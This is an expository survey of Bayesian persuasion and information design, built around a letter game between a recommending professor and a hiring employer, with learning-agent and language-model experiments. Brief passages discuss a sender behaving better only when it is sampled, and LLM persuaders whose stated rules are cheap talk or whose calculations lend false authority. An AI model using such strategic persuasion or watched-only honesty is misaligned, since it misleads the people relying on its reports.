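Fines and lost trust deter a professor who already knows a candidate is weak from lying about it. Committing to a published rule removes the decision whether to lie, so even an employer who will never deal with the professor again can count on the letters following the rule.

### A published rule and a rational reader

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out what a sender can achieve by committing to a disclosure rule in advance. The sender publishes a signalling scheme, which gives the probability of each message in each state. Chance then determines the state, and the sender draws a message with the probabilities published for that state. The receiver uses the scheme and Bayes' rule to work out from the message how likely each state is, then takes the action that is best for itself.

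In their main example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Three defendants in ten are guilty, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones, and must report its results honestly. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but still convicts 60% of defendants.

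Publishing the scheme also rules out babbling, because the receiver can learn from it what each message means. Schools make a similar commitment when they adopt a coarse grading policy, as do drug companies that must register a trial's design before enrolling patients.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, divide the assumption into three parts: the sender chooses the scheme in advance, describes it honestly and then follows it. We assume for now that all three hold, although a real receiver often cannot check whether the sender follows the scheme.

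### Solving the letter game

The sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, because it can merge any messages that lead to the same action. Each message can therefore be a recommendation. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, write the sender's problem as a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Let λ(θ) be the probability of state θ and φ(a | θ) the probability of recommending action a in that state. If the sender's payoff is s(θ, a) and the receiver's is r(θ, a), the sender maximises

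Σ_θ Σₐ λ(θ) φ(a | θ) s(θ, a)

subject to two sets of conditions:

1. In each state, the probabilities φ(a | θ) are not negative and add up to 1.
2. For every recommended action a and every alternative b, Σ_θ λ(θ) φ(a | θ) [r(θ, a) − r(θ, b)] ≥ 0.

The second set contains the obedience constraints, which make every recommendation worth following.

In the letter game, let x be the share of strong candidates whom the professor recommends and y the share of weak ones. If the employer follows the letters, the professor's average payoff is x/3 + 2y/3. The employer's average payoff from hiring the recommended candidates is x/3 − 2y/3, so it follows a recommendation only if y is at most x/2. The employer must also be willing to reject everyone else, and it always is when y is at most x/2. The professor's best choice is therefore x = 1 and y = 1/2.

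| Weak candidates recommended | Candidates recommended | Strong among those recommended | Professor's average | Employer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | All | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One in four | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Half | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| All | All | 1/3 | 0 (no hires) | 0 |

A more elaborate set of letters would not help the professor. Whatever the letters are, the employer's beliefs after reading them must average to the original 1/3, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. The employer hires only when its belief is at least 1/2, so it can hire at most two candidates in three.

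At the professor's optimum, the employer is indifferent between hiring and rejecting a recommended candidate, and the theory assumes that it hires. A cautious professor would recommend slightly fewer weak candidates. If the professor recommends 45% of them, for example, the professor averages 0.63 and the employer 0.03.

### Whether the letters are truthful

Half of the recommendations under the professor's best rule go to weak candidates. An employer who knows the rule will correctly infer that a recommended candidate has an even chance of being strong, but one who has never seen it will probably assume the candidate is strong and be wrong half the time. Dughmi and Xu point out that a signal in this model has no meaning beyond the probabilities it leads the receiver to assign. The professor could label the two letters "A" and "B" without writing anything false, and an informed employer would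 make the same decisions.

The informed employer is perfectly calibrated, and the letters reduce the average squared error of its beliefs from 2/9 to 1/6. But its average payoff is 0 with or without them, and it still gives even odds of being strong to some candidates whom the professor knows to be weak.

The behavioural test of belief that Sahbane and colleagues used would not distinguish between the two employers. Both hire the recommended candidate, just as they would if they had seen that the candidate was strong, so by that test both believe the candidate is strong. If belief is measured in probabilities, however, only the uninformed employer has been misled. Publishing the rule protects an employer from false beliefs about what the letters mean, but it doesn't make the professor reveal everything.

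### What would make the professor disclose more

Some senders would choose full disclosure anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best policy depends on how the sender's payoff changes with the receiver's belief. If the payoff rises faster and faster as the belief increases, full disclosure is best. Suppose the professor's payoff were the square of the probability that the employer gives to a candidate being strong. Truthful letters would then give an average payoff of 1/3, and silence only 1/9. If the payoff were the square root of that probability, truthful letters would still average 1/3, but silence would average 0.58 and be the best policy. In the letter game, the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the belief reaches 1/2, so the professor does best by raising the belief to exactly 1/2 for as many candidates as possible.

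Lin, Zhu and colleagues distinguish the professor's advantage of proposing a rule first from that of knowing more. If the employer could commit first, it could announce that it would hire nobody unless the letters were fully truthful. The professor would accept, since 1/3 is better than nothing. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair bargain, gives the same result. It maximises the product of the two sides' gains, here (1/3 + 2y/3)(1/3 − 2y/3), which is highest when y = 0.

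They tested the effect of proposing first by having OpenAI's o3 model play both sides of a persuasion game. The most either side could get was 2/3. When only one side could make proposals, it averaged 0.66 over 12 runs. When the sides took turns, the side whose proposal succeeded averaged 0.49, about halfway between an even split and taking everything.

Adding another professor can also lead to full disclosure. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that if two professors know the same candidate, it is an equilibrium for both to reveal everything, because when one does, the other can't change the employer's belief. But if both professors gain from every hire, they prefer another equilibrium, in which one recommends half of the weak candidates as before and the other sends blank letters. This gives both the maximum payoff of 2/3.

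Hossain, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that full revelation is the only equilibrium when the senders' interests are directly opposed and enough messages are available. Their own experiments did not assume opposed interests, and the neural networks reached outcomes better for the senders than full revelation. An employer therefore has reason to look for a second adviser who would lose from a bad hire, since another professor with the same motive may add nothing.

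### Learning a rule the receiver will follow

To solve the linear programme, a sender has to know both sides' payoffs and the probability of every state, and there can be very many states. An adviser comparing ten stocks, each with low, medium or high returns, faces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. Dughmi and Xu found an efficient method for options whose odds are independent and identical, but proved that computing the sender's best payoff is generally intractable when the odds differ between options.

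If the sender's probabilities are slightly wrong, the rule can fail completely. Suppose the professor thinks that 35% of candidates are strong, when the true share is one in three. The rule that looks best to the professor then recommends 54% of weak candidates. Only 48% of the recommended candidates are strong, so an employer who knows the true share hires nobody.

In *Sequential Information Design*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) guard against this with a learning algorithm that is optimistic about payoffs, to encourage exploration, but pessimistic about the odds. It uses a scheme that receivers would follow under any odds close to its current estimate. If the professor knew only that at least 30% of candidates were strong, she could safely recommend 43% of weak candidates and would earn 0.62 instead of 0.67. The safety margin shrinks as the estimate improves. Over T rounds, the average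 shortfall from the best scheme falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many rounds roughly halve it. The guarantee covers receivers who consider only their present payoff.

Learning may take longer if the receiver has other information that the sender cannot see. For a receiver with two actions, *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) gives an algorithm whose bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds.

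Sreenivas and Larson had both sides of the letter game learn by trial and reward. The professor chose a rule for 50 candidates at a time, and the employer saw the rule along with each letter. Over 100 trials of 200,000 letters each, the professor settled mainly on two rules. One recommended every strong candidate and 45% of the weak ones, and the other was the same rule with the two letters swapped. This is almost the best rule and should earn the professor 0.63, but the professor averaged 0.54 and the employer 0.06. Exploration during training probably explains much of the professor's shortfall.

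They also tested a larger task in which the receiver collected apples on a grid and the sender, who could see the whole grid, partly preferred diamonds. The sender chose how often to give the advice that was best for the receiver, and otherwise gave the advice that was best for itself. The lowest honest share p that the receiver will accept is

p = (U₀ − V_S) / (V_R − V_S)

where U₀ is what the receiver earns alone, V_R what it earns from advice in its own interest and V_S what it earns from advice in the sender's interest. In the letter game these are 0, 1/3 and −1/3, which gives p = 1/2.

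The formula implies that a receiver that does better alone can demand more honest advice. When the agents' interests were moderately misaligned, a receiver that saw about half of the grid averaged 46.6 and the sender 32.2. When the receiver saw only a tenth, it averaged 33.2 and the sender 49.5.

Letting the sender charge for its advice often made the advice more honest but left the receiver worse off. Even when both agents wanted only apples, charging cut the average reward of a receiver with poor vision from 53.7 to 6.3, so a sender can give good advice and still take most of the benefit.

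An employer who has to infer the rule from experience is harder to persuade. Under the professor's best rule, there is a 38% chance that most of the first ten recommended candidates will be weak, and an employer who judged the recommendations by those ten would stop hiring. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) examines how schemes designed for a fully informed receiver perform worse when the receiver has to infer the rule, and proposes alternatives that are easier to learn.

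### Training without an announced rule

Lin and colleagues, whose letter game provides the running example, studied agents that learn together without any announcement, in a setting they call a Markov signalling game. At each step, the sender sees the full state s and the receiver sees only part of it, o. The sender chooses message σ with probability φ(σ | s, o), and the receiver chooses action a with probability π(a | o, σ). The state and action determine both agents' rewards and the probabilities of the next state, so the message affects these only through the action. The letter game is a single-step version in which the receiver sees only the letter.

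An ordinary policy-gradient method treats the receiver as part of the environment. Lin and colleagues add a term for the receiver's response and call the result the signalling gradient:

∇V ∝ E[ W(s, a) (∇ log φ(σ | s, o) + ∇ log π(a | o, σ)) ]

W(s, a) is the total reward the sender can expect if the receiver takes action a in state s. The symbol ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the sender's network. The first term changes how often the sender uses each message, and the second accounts for how changing the message would change the receiver's action. To calculate the second term, the program replaces the sampled message with a smooth approximation and traces its effect through the receiver's network.

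They argue that the ordinary gradient is biased because it lacks the second term. That seems too strong. If the receiver's policy is fixed and the sender picks from a list of messages, the ordinary gradient is correct on average, because the sender's reward already reflects how the receiver responds. The experiments support the second term better than this argument does.

The second part of the method adapts the obedience constraints. A learning sender will sometimes recommend the wrong action, and a receiver that can only obey or ignore its recommendations may soon ignore them all. Lin and colleagues therefore let messages describe the state instead. Their extended obedience constraints require, for every pair of messages σ and σ′,

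Σₛ d(s) φ(σ | s, o) Σₐ [π(a | o, σ) − π(a | o, σ′)] W_R(s, a) ≥ 0

where d(s) is how often state s occurs and W_R is the receiver's expected total reward. A receiver that gets σ must do at least as well with its usual response to σ as it would with its usual response to σ′. If the employer hires after message 1 and not after message 0, the constraint on message 1 is x/3 − 2y/3 ≥ 0, the same as before. The program estimates these quantities from play and penalises the sender for violations, with a weight λ that the designer chooses.

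If the employer already ignores the letters, its responses to σ and σ′ are the same, so the left side is zero and the constraint has no effect on training. The constraint can therefore help keep a channel from collapsing, but it can't restore one that already has.

### Three outcomes in the letter game

Lin and colleagues compared five training methods on the letter game, with at least 15 random seeds for each plotted curve. One of the methods was DIAL, an earlier method for cooperative agents, which adjusts the sender's messages using feedback from the receiver's learning. The payoffs in the table are the theoretical values for each outcome.

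| How the professor learned | Outcome | Professor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Babbling | 0 | 0 |
| Signalling gradient | Babbling | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | Truthful letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary policy gradient with obedience constraints | Professor's best rule | 2/3 | 0 |
| Signalling gradient with obedience constraints | Professor's best rule | 2/3 | 0 |

DIAL produced truthful letters because it didn't use the professor's reward. The professor learns only to help the employer, so it has no reason to recommend a weak candidate. This works well for a designer who is free to ignore the sender's interests, but it doesn't show how to keep a self-interested sender honest.

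The obedience constraints largely take the place of a commitment, although Lin and colleagues describe their approach as lifting the commitment assumption because the professor never announces a rule. The designer builds the constraints into the professor's training, and without them the self-interested professor ended up babbling. A professor who could drop the constraints after winning the employer's trust would gain by recommending everyone.

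### Requiring a larger benefit for the employer

An employer that gains nothing from the letters loses little by ignoring them. If it cares about later candidates, it might refuse to hire anyone for a while to force the professor to be more honest. To give the employer a reason to cooperate, Lin and colleagues added a stricter constraint, requiring the sum of the left sides over all pairs of messages to be at least a positive number ε.

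They measured the professor's honesty as

|φ(1 | strong) − φ(1 | weak)|.

The measure is 1 for truthful letters, 0.5 for the professor's best rule and 0 when the letters don't depend on the candidate. Because it uses an absolute value, reversed letters also score 1, so it measures how informative the letters are, not whether they are truthful.

Honesty rose as ε and the penalty weight λ increased, and levelled off when ε reached about 0.15 or λ about 3.75, by which point the professor was very honest. In theory, the professor loses exactly what the employer gains from this honesty, because their payoffs add up to 2/3 as long as the employer hires every strong candidate. The designer has to decide how to divide this total, because the obedience constraints allow any rule from full honesty to recommending half of the weak candidates.

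### Longer games and access to the receiver

The signalling gradient made little difference in the letter game, as Lin and colleagues expected for a one-step game. They found it essential in a longer task called Reaching Goals. The receiver moves around a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 grid for 50 steps. It earns a reward for reaching green apples, while the sender earns one only when the receiver reaches a red apple. After every step, each agent receives a penalty based on the receiver's distance from that agent's apple. The receiver sees only its own position, so it depends on the sender to find out where the green apple is.

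They judged success mainly by the sender's reward, so the task tests whether a sender can learn to persuade, not whether it becomes honest. The sender earned less when the receiver could also see the green apple. Senders in Sreenivas and Larson's grid similarly earned less when the receiver could see more.

The method requires unusually close access to the receiver during training. The sender's program has to trace each message's effect through the receiver's policy, and the constraints also require the receiver's observations and an estimate of its rewards. This access is practical when one designer trains both agents in a simulation, and the sender no longer needs it after training. If the receiver belongs to someone else, the sender would have to estimate the receiver's policy from its behaviour.

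Lin and colleagues suggest that the training partner can stand in for other receivers, and that the trained sender should be able to persuade any rational receiver. That can work only if the new receiver understands the sender's code, which differed between training runs. If a professor used the best rule but the employer read the code in reverse, the employer would hire only the candidates without a recommendation, all of whom are weak.

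## When the receiver cannot be sure of the sender's commitment

A published rule is worth little if the professor can secretly override it. The employer cannot tell from a letter whether the professor followed the rule, and so has to judge how often the professor follows it.

### A rule that binds only some of the time

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model this doubt as a probability. With probability χ, the message is generated by the published rule. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and sends whatever message serves it best. The receiver knows χ but cannot tell whether the message it received came from the rule or was chosen by the sender.

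In the letter game, a professor who is free to choose recommends everyone. Suppose the rule recommends every strong candidate and a share y of the weak ones. A weak candidate then gets a recommendation with probability χy + (1 − χ). Weak candidates are twice as common as strong ones, so the employer hires on recommendation only if this probability is at most 1/2, which means

y ≤ (χ − 1/2)/χ.

| χ | Most weak candidates the rule can recommend | Employer's average under that rule | Employer's average if the rule is truthful |
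|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.5 | No letter gets anyone hired | 0 | 0 |

The professor's best average stays at 2/3 as χ falls to 1/2, because half of the weak candidates still get recommendations, some from the rule and the rest from the professor. Just below 1/2, the average drops to 0. A self-interested professor has no reason to strengthen the commitment beyond χ = 1/2. The employer would benefit from a stronger commitment only if the rule were stricter than the one the professor would choose.

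In other games, a less reliable sender has to reveal more. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, and 1 if it is less sure but not too pessimistic. When χ is 1, the leader chooses a vague report, and the firm gains nothing from reading it. When χ is 2/3, only a fully revealing report can persuade the firm to invest 2, so the leader commissions one. The firm's average profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3, while average investment falls from 1.5 to 1.33. With any lower χ, investment falls to 1.

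These calculations, like the earlier ones, assume that an indifferent employer hires. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that this kind of assumption is usually harmless. It is harmless if every action the receiver might take is the only best action at some belief. It matters if, for example, a judge sees two sentences as equally good and the prosecutor strongly prefers one of them.

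### Checking only the number of recommendations

An employer who can't see how the professor chose each letter may still be able to count how many of each kind the professor sends. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a rule for choosing messages credible if the sender cannot gain by switching to another rule that sends each message just as often as the original, given how the receiver responds.

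In their first example, 30% of a dealer's used cars are good. The dealer gets 2 for each car sold, 1 for keeping a good car and 0 for keeping a bad one. With full commitment, the dealer would use the same proportions as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, passing every good car and three in seven of the bad ones, for a pass rate of 60%. But the dealer could secretly fail all the good cars and pass bad ones in their place. The pass rate would still be 60%, and the dealer's average payoff would rise from 1.2 to 1.5. Any test that led to sales would create the same temptation, so buyers get no useful information and nobody buys a car.

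The second example has the same proportions, but the sender is a school that gains 2 from placing a good student and 1 from placing a weak one. Swapping a good student for a weak one would hurt the school, so the full-commitment rule is credible.

The professor in the letter game is an intermediate case between the dealer and the school. Every hire is worth 1 to the professor, so swapping a strong candidate for a weak one changes nothing, and every rule is credible under Lin and Liu's definition. This includes truthful letters, which an employer might try to obtain by allowing one recommendation for every three candidates. But the quota gives the professor no reason to be honest. If the professor slightly preferred to keep strong students as assistants, all the recommendations would go to weak candidates, and an employer who trusted them would average −1/3. A small reward for accurate letters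 would lead the professor to recommend the strong candidates instead.

A quota also needs a large batch of candidates. Among three candidates, exactly one is strong only 44% of the time.

### Evidence that a sender can hide but not forge

Suppose the professor can enclose exam papers that prove a strong candidate is strong, but cannot forge them. The professor encloses them for every strong candidate, because that gets the candidate hired, so the employer infers that a candidate without papers is weak. Each side averages 1/3, as with truthful letters, although the professor has made no commitment and the two may never meet again.

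The same reasoning works with more than two grades. Suppose candidates have scores of 90, 70 or 50, equally often, and an employer pays each candidate according to the score it expects. If everyone stayed silent, the expected score would be 70, so candidates with 90 show their results. The average among the silent is then 60, so candidates with 70 show theirs too. Only candidates with 50 are left, so the employer takes silence to mean a score of 50. Economists call this process unravelling.

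Unravelling stops early if some candidates have no results to show. Suppose half of the candidates in each group never took the exam. Those with 90 or 70 still reveal their scores, but those with 50 stay silent, as the untested must. The employer then estimates a silent candidate at 65, so those with 50 gain 15 points by not revealing their scores. Unravelling also fails if the employer doesn't consider what a silent candidate might be withholding.

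### Tests run in private

A professor who doesn't yet know a candidate's ability can also mislead by running several tests and showing only the best result. Drug companies face a similar temptation with trials they run after a drug's approval. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a study of 4,209 trials whose results legally had to be reported to the US regulator within a year. Companies and other sponsors met that deadline for only about 41% of them.

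In Dai and colleagues' model, the sender runs one public experiment and may then run more in private. If the receiver knows that the sender can run exactly three private experiments, the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by running three uninformative ones and showing all the results. The problem arises when the receiver doesn't know how many the sender can run.

Suppose a receiver takes action 0 if the chance of a good state is below 1/3, action 3 if it is above 2/3 and action 2 in between, and the sender wants the highest action. If the public experiment leaves the chance at 1/2, the sender can privately find out the state and reveal it only if it is good. This raises the action from 2 to 3 in good states. In bad states, the action stays at 2 if the receiver doesn't expect the sender to do this, but a receiver who does expect it will suspect a bad state when the sender reveals nothing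 more. Dai and colleagues prove that, if the receiver is uncertain enough about the number of experiments, the sender cannot get its full-commitment payoff in games like this one.

This problem does not arise in the letter game. Under the professor's best rule, the employer believes either that a candidate is certainly weak or that the candidate has an even chance of being strong. No further evidence can help a candidate who is certainly weak, and one with an even chance already gets the job. The professor can therefore still average 2/3 in at least one equilibrium.

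*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) also removes the public experiment and shows that the sender can often still do as well as it would with full commitment. The sender repeats one experiment as many times as it can and shows the best result, and the receiver allows for the results it hasn't seen.

Suppose the professor can run either one or two tests per candidate, with equal probability, and the employer doesn't know which. Strong candidates always pass. If weak ones pass each test 38% of the time, half of them will have at least one pass to show. Taken at face value, a pass means a 57% chance that the candidate is strong. The employer corrects this to 50% and is still willing to hire.

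The two papers appear to disagree about the game with three actions because they differ on what the receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows any belief, even one that the evidence rules out, so the receiver can disbelieve a sender who unexpectedly proves that the state is good. Dai and colleagues don't allow this, which seems more reasonable. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar restriction, they need a further condition, which matches Dai and colleagues' condition if the sender cares only about the receiver's action.

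The employer does worse when the professor designs the tests. Its average payoff is then 0, compared with 1/3 when the professor already knows each candidate's ability and can only prove it or stay silent.

### Learning the rule from past letters

If the professor follows a fixed rule but doesn't announce it, the employer can try to learn it from experience. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, the receiver sees the true state after every round and counts how often each message accompanied each state. The sender loses more from the receiver's errors when there are many messages, and when the receiver's belief after a message is close to the point where it would change its action.

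Under the professor's best rule, half of the recommended candidates are strong on average, which is exactly the employer's threshold for hiring, so more experience doesn't help. An employer who hires only if at least half of the earlier recommended candidates were strong refuses 38% of the time after ten recommendations and 46% after 100. If the professor recommends a quarter of the weak candidates instead of half, the employer refuses only 8% of the time after ten recommendations and almost never after 100.

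The stricter rule then gives the professor an average reward of 0.46 per candidate after ten recommendations, compared with 0.42 for the rule that would be best if the employer knew it. A self-interested professor can therefore be more honest when the employer has to learn the rule from examples.

Learning can take a long time when there are many possible states. In one family of games with n states, the number of rounds the receiver needs before the sender gets close to its best payoff grows at least as fast as n⁴. In a similar game where the receiver only has to learn how often the other player takes each action, growth of n³ log n is enough. In a simulated city with 40 locations, where alerts were meant to steer visitors away from incidents, a scheme tuned for people with 100 rounds of experience relied on two main messages, compared with four in the scheme for people who already knew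 the rule.

A trusted third party could provide this experience in advance. In *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, Zhang and Li (2026) study a sender whose rule binds with a fixed probability, as in the χ calculation. But the receiver doesn't know which of several possible senders it faces. A certifier publishes a sample of recommendations with the true states, and the channel opens only if following every recommendation is the receiver's best choice given that sample.

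Suppose the employer thinks the professor is equally likely to recommend 25% or 80% of weak candidates, counting both the letters determined by the rule and those the professor chooses. The average is 52.5%, so the employer hires nobody. If a certified sample shows that the professor recommended three out of ten weak candidates, the odds become about 318 to 1 in favour of 25%, and the employer can safely hire without knowing which letters came from the rule.

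The certifier has to guarantee that the records are genuine, that the sender could not influence them and that the sender will behave the same way afterwards. The last guarantee would fail if the sender can tell when it is being sampled and recommends fewer weak candidates only then.

### Language models that state their own rule

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, replaced the two possible letters with ordinary text. One language model plays the professor, who sees a written description of the student, and another plays the recruiter. Each side's strategy is a prompt, which might control how much detail the letter gives. The program finds the best mix of the prompts tried so far, searches for a new prompt that does better against the other side's mix, and repeats. Li and colleagues report that this method reproduced the known solutions to classic persuasion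 problems and also worked in courtroom and law-enforcement scenarios.

The program puts the professor's rule in the recruiter's prompt, so the recruiter doesn't have to discover it. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the sender instead states the rule during the conversation. A car dealer might say that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance that he is lying about it. The listener can use this number to work out how much to trust the dealer's description.

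He and colleagues tested eight models as persuaders and five as listeners in 100 scenarios. The persuader also received the probabilities and payoffs in one condition, but had to infer them in the other. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded.

| Persuader's method | Given the numbers | Inferring the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| States its rule and shows the calculation | 98% | 87% |
| States its rule in everyday language | 83% | 96% |
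| Ordinary persuasion | 58% | 84% |
| Emotional appeals and other rhetoric | 56% | 86% |

Part of the effect came from how the mathematics looked. With a newer DeepSeek model and listeners that knew about Bayesian persuasion, messages with correct calculations succeeded 80% of the time, those with irrelevant calculations 75%, and those with incorrect calculations 56%. Twenty-five AI researchers who compared the messages tended to prefer those that stated a rule. Some said the calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when they hadn't fully checked them.

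The success rate counts acceptances, whether or not the persuader described itself accurately. Nothing in the method makes the dealer honest 20% of the time, so the stated rule is cheap talk too. A professor could claim to recommend only half of the weak candidates and then recommend them all.

A designer could bind a model to its stated rule by having a separate program draw each recommendation with the published probabilities and letting the model write only the wording. The model then could not choose which weak candidates get a recommendation. But if the program relied on the model to report whether each candidate was strong, the model could misreport that instead. Certified samples and a public record of accuracy would each reveal some departures from the rule. *Persuasion for the long run* (Best and Quigley, 2024) shows that such a record can replace commitment if its published summaries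 are suitably coarse.

### Receivers can commit too

An employer who commits first can demand fully truthful letters. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues argue that a long relationship makes this possible. A receiver who knows both sides' payoffs can calculate how much each side gets under any rule, and can announce how it will respond before the sender learns any of the states. If the employer refuses the professor's best rule, the professor loses 2/3 per candidate and the employer loses nothing.

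Lin, Zhu and colleagues used language models to test whether repeated persuasion works like bargaining. They first gave five models 62 problems with known solutions. The answers of OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with the solutions at 0.89 and 0.85, and those of the other three models at 0.28 to 0.49. The top two models then played repeated persuasion games, and their results correlated with the bargaining predictions at about 0.94 and 0.93.

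In a plain bargaining game with the same possible payoffs, o3 averaged 0.67 when one side made every offer and 0.40 when the sides took turns. The drop in persuasion was similar, from 0.66 to 0.49. But the prompts told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the results show how capable models solve the game, not what agents would learn by playing it.

An employer who gets the professor to accept a truthful rule still has to find out whether the professor follows it. If the rule writes 80% of the letters and the professor chooses the rest, demanding a truthful rule raises the employer's average payoff from 0 to 0.20. Fully truthful letters would add another 0.13, but that requires preventing the professor from overriding the rule.

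## Whether learning agents arrive at the truthful outcome

Many incentive-compatible mechanisms make truth-telling an agent's best strategy only if the other agents are truthful too. Learning agents start from random or half-trained behaviour and must adapt to partners who are also changing. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, point out that Q-learning finds the best response to opponents whose strategies stay fixed, but is not guaranteed to converge when all agents learn at once.

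Learning agents may converge on babbling, where messages carry no information, even when their interests match. Garrido-Merchán argues that such agents need something to steer them towards a better equilibrium, and that a better optimiser is not the solution.

### How willing partners end up babbling

Suppose the professor in the letter game shares the employer's payoff, so neither has any reason to mislead the other. Both keep tables of estimates that start at 0 and are updated with a learning rate of 0.1. At first the professor randomly recommends half of the strong candidates and half of the weak ones.

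1. The employer tries hiring after a recommendation. Two candidates in three are weak, so its first three hires might earn −1, −1 and 1. Its estimate for hiring moves to −0.1, −0.19 and then −0.07, and over many trials it hovers around −1/3. The estimate for hiring without a recommendation goes the same way.
2. Not hiring earns 0, so the employer soon hires almost nobody, whatever the letter says.
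3. Both letters now earn the professor the same. The employer's occasional random hires don't help, because they are equally likely after either letter. The professor goes on writing at random.
4. By chance, the professor drifts towards recommending 60% of strong candidates and 40% of weak ones. A recommended candidate then has a 43% chance of being strong, so hiring still loses money. The employer keeps ignoring the letters, and the professor earns nothing for the improvement.

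The employer would break even by following the letters only if the drift reached 67% and 33%. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes the general problem. If one action is clearly best without any messages, a receiver should ignore a sender whose messages are close to random. Training bonuses that encourage exploration make this worse by keeping the messages close to random.

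### A receiver that always knows the code

Calvano and colleagues found that babbling does not persist when the receiver reacts to every small change in how the sender uses messages. In their model, the state is one of K evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and the sender is a Q-learner. The receiver always knows how often the sender uses each message in each state, and responds with the average state for the message it gets.

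Suppose the sender and receiver have the same interests, and the sender happens to use one message slightly more often when the state is 0.9. The receiver responds to that message with an action slightly above 0.5. This raises the payoff at 0.9, so the sender uses the message more often there, and the receiver's action rises further. The higher action lowers the message's payoff in low states, so the sender stops using it there. The employer in the letter game can only hire or reject, so a small change in the letters has no such effect.

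Calvano and colleagues prove that if learning converges and there is little random exploration, it ends close to an equilibrium with three properties. Each message covers an unbroken range of states, the middle state shares its messages with no other state, and neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the least informative code with these properties gives each of the three middle states its own message and divides the states on either side into groups of two, three and four, with the largest at the ends. Even this code achieves 98% of the improvement in payoffs that full information would bring. The guaranteed share approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

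In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the final codes achieved between 98.0% and 99.5%. Another 1,000 started from full truth and ended between 98.5% and 99.7%, so even those senders lost some of their truthfulness. Exploration causes this loss. Because the sender sometimes picks messages at random, the receiver responds more cautiously to a message for an extreme state. The sender then gains by exaggerating, and the extreme states come to share a message. When the researchers reduced the randomness in the sender's choices very slowly, the sender nearly always learned to reveal everything.

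### A biased sender never settles

Calvano and colleagues prove that once the sender's bias b exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states), learning cannot settle at any equilibrium, including those that Crawford and Sobel found. Since learning can converge only to an equilibrium, the sender's code must keep changing.

To see why, suppose b is 0.1 and the code is currently exact. When the state is 0.3, the sender wants an action of 0.4, so it learns to send the message for 0.4. The receiver knows this and now responds to that message with 0.35. When the state is 0.4, the sender wants 0.5, so it has even more reason to move to a higher message. As the sender keeps moving up, it stops using the lowest message except when it picks at random. The receiver can then infer nothing about the state from that message, so it responds with about 0.5. The sender then adopts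 the message for states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

Every simulation with a bias of 0.1 or 0.2 ended in cycles of this kind. The sender used fixed messages for one or more groups of the highest states, while its messages for lower states kept changing but almost fully revealed the state. Both sides earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. In the continuous version of the game, that equilibrium distinguishes only two ranges of states at either bias.

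These messages are informative but hardly truthful. The sender always tries to exaggerate, and the receiver avoids being misled only because it knows the current code. A receiver using an old version of the code would choose actions that are too high. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver learned more slowly than the sender, the cycles might collapse into babbling. They also tried giving messages a natural meaning, either by slightly penalizing the sender for departing from it or by including some receivers who take messages literally. The same patterns appeared, but the sender learned to use the natural vocabulary.

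Reducing the randomness slowly during training helps a sender whose interests match the receiver's, but slowing the reduction beyond some point lowers a biased sender's payoff. A designer who doesn't know whether the sender is biased cannot choose a speed that suits both cases.

### How truth reinforces itself under peer prediction

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two agents who report on one task after another under Correlated Agreement. Here the deduction applies when an agent's report matches the other's report on the previous task. Each agent can report its true opinion, report the opposite, always say "strong" or always say "weak".

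A common standard for learning agents is "no regret", which requires that in the long run no single fixed option would have earned a higher average reward. Feng and colleagues prove that meeting this standard does not guarantee truthful reports under any mechanism that pays according to a fixed number of recent reports. Two agents could follow a prearranged sequence of reports that ignores the candidates and still have no regret.

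They then prove convergence for agents that choose based on the total each option would have earned so far. The agent must use the same formula in every round, treat the options alike and never prefer an option with a lower total. As one option's lead grows, the probability of choosing it must approach 1. Fixed-parameter versions of two standard methods, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, meet these conditions. The agents' opinions must also be positively correlated, with each kind of agreement more common than either kind of disagreement.

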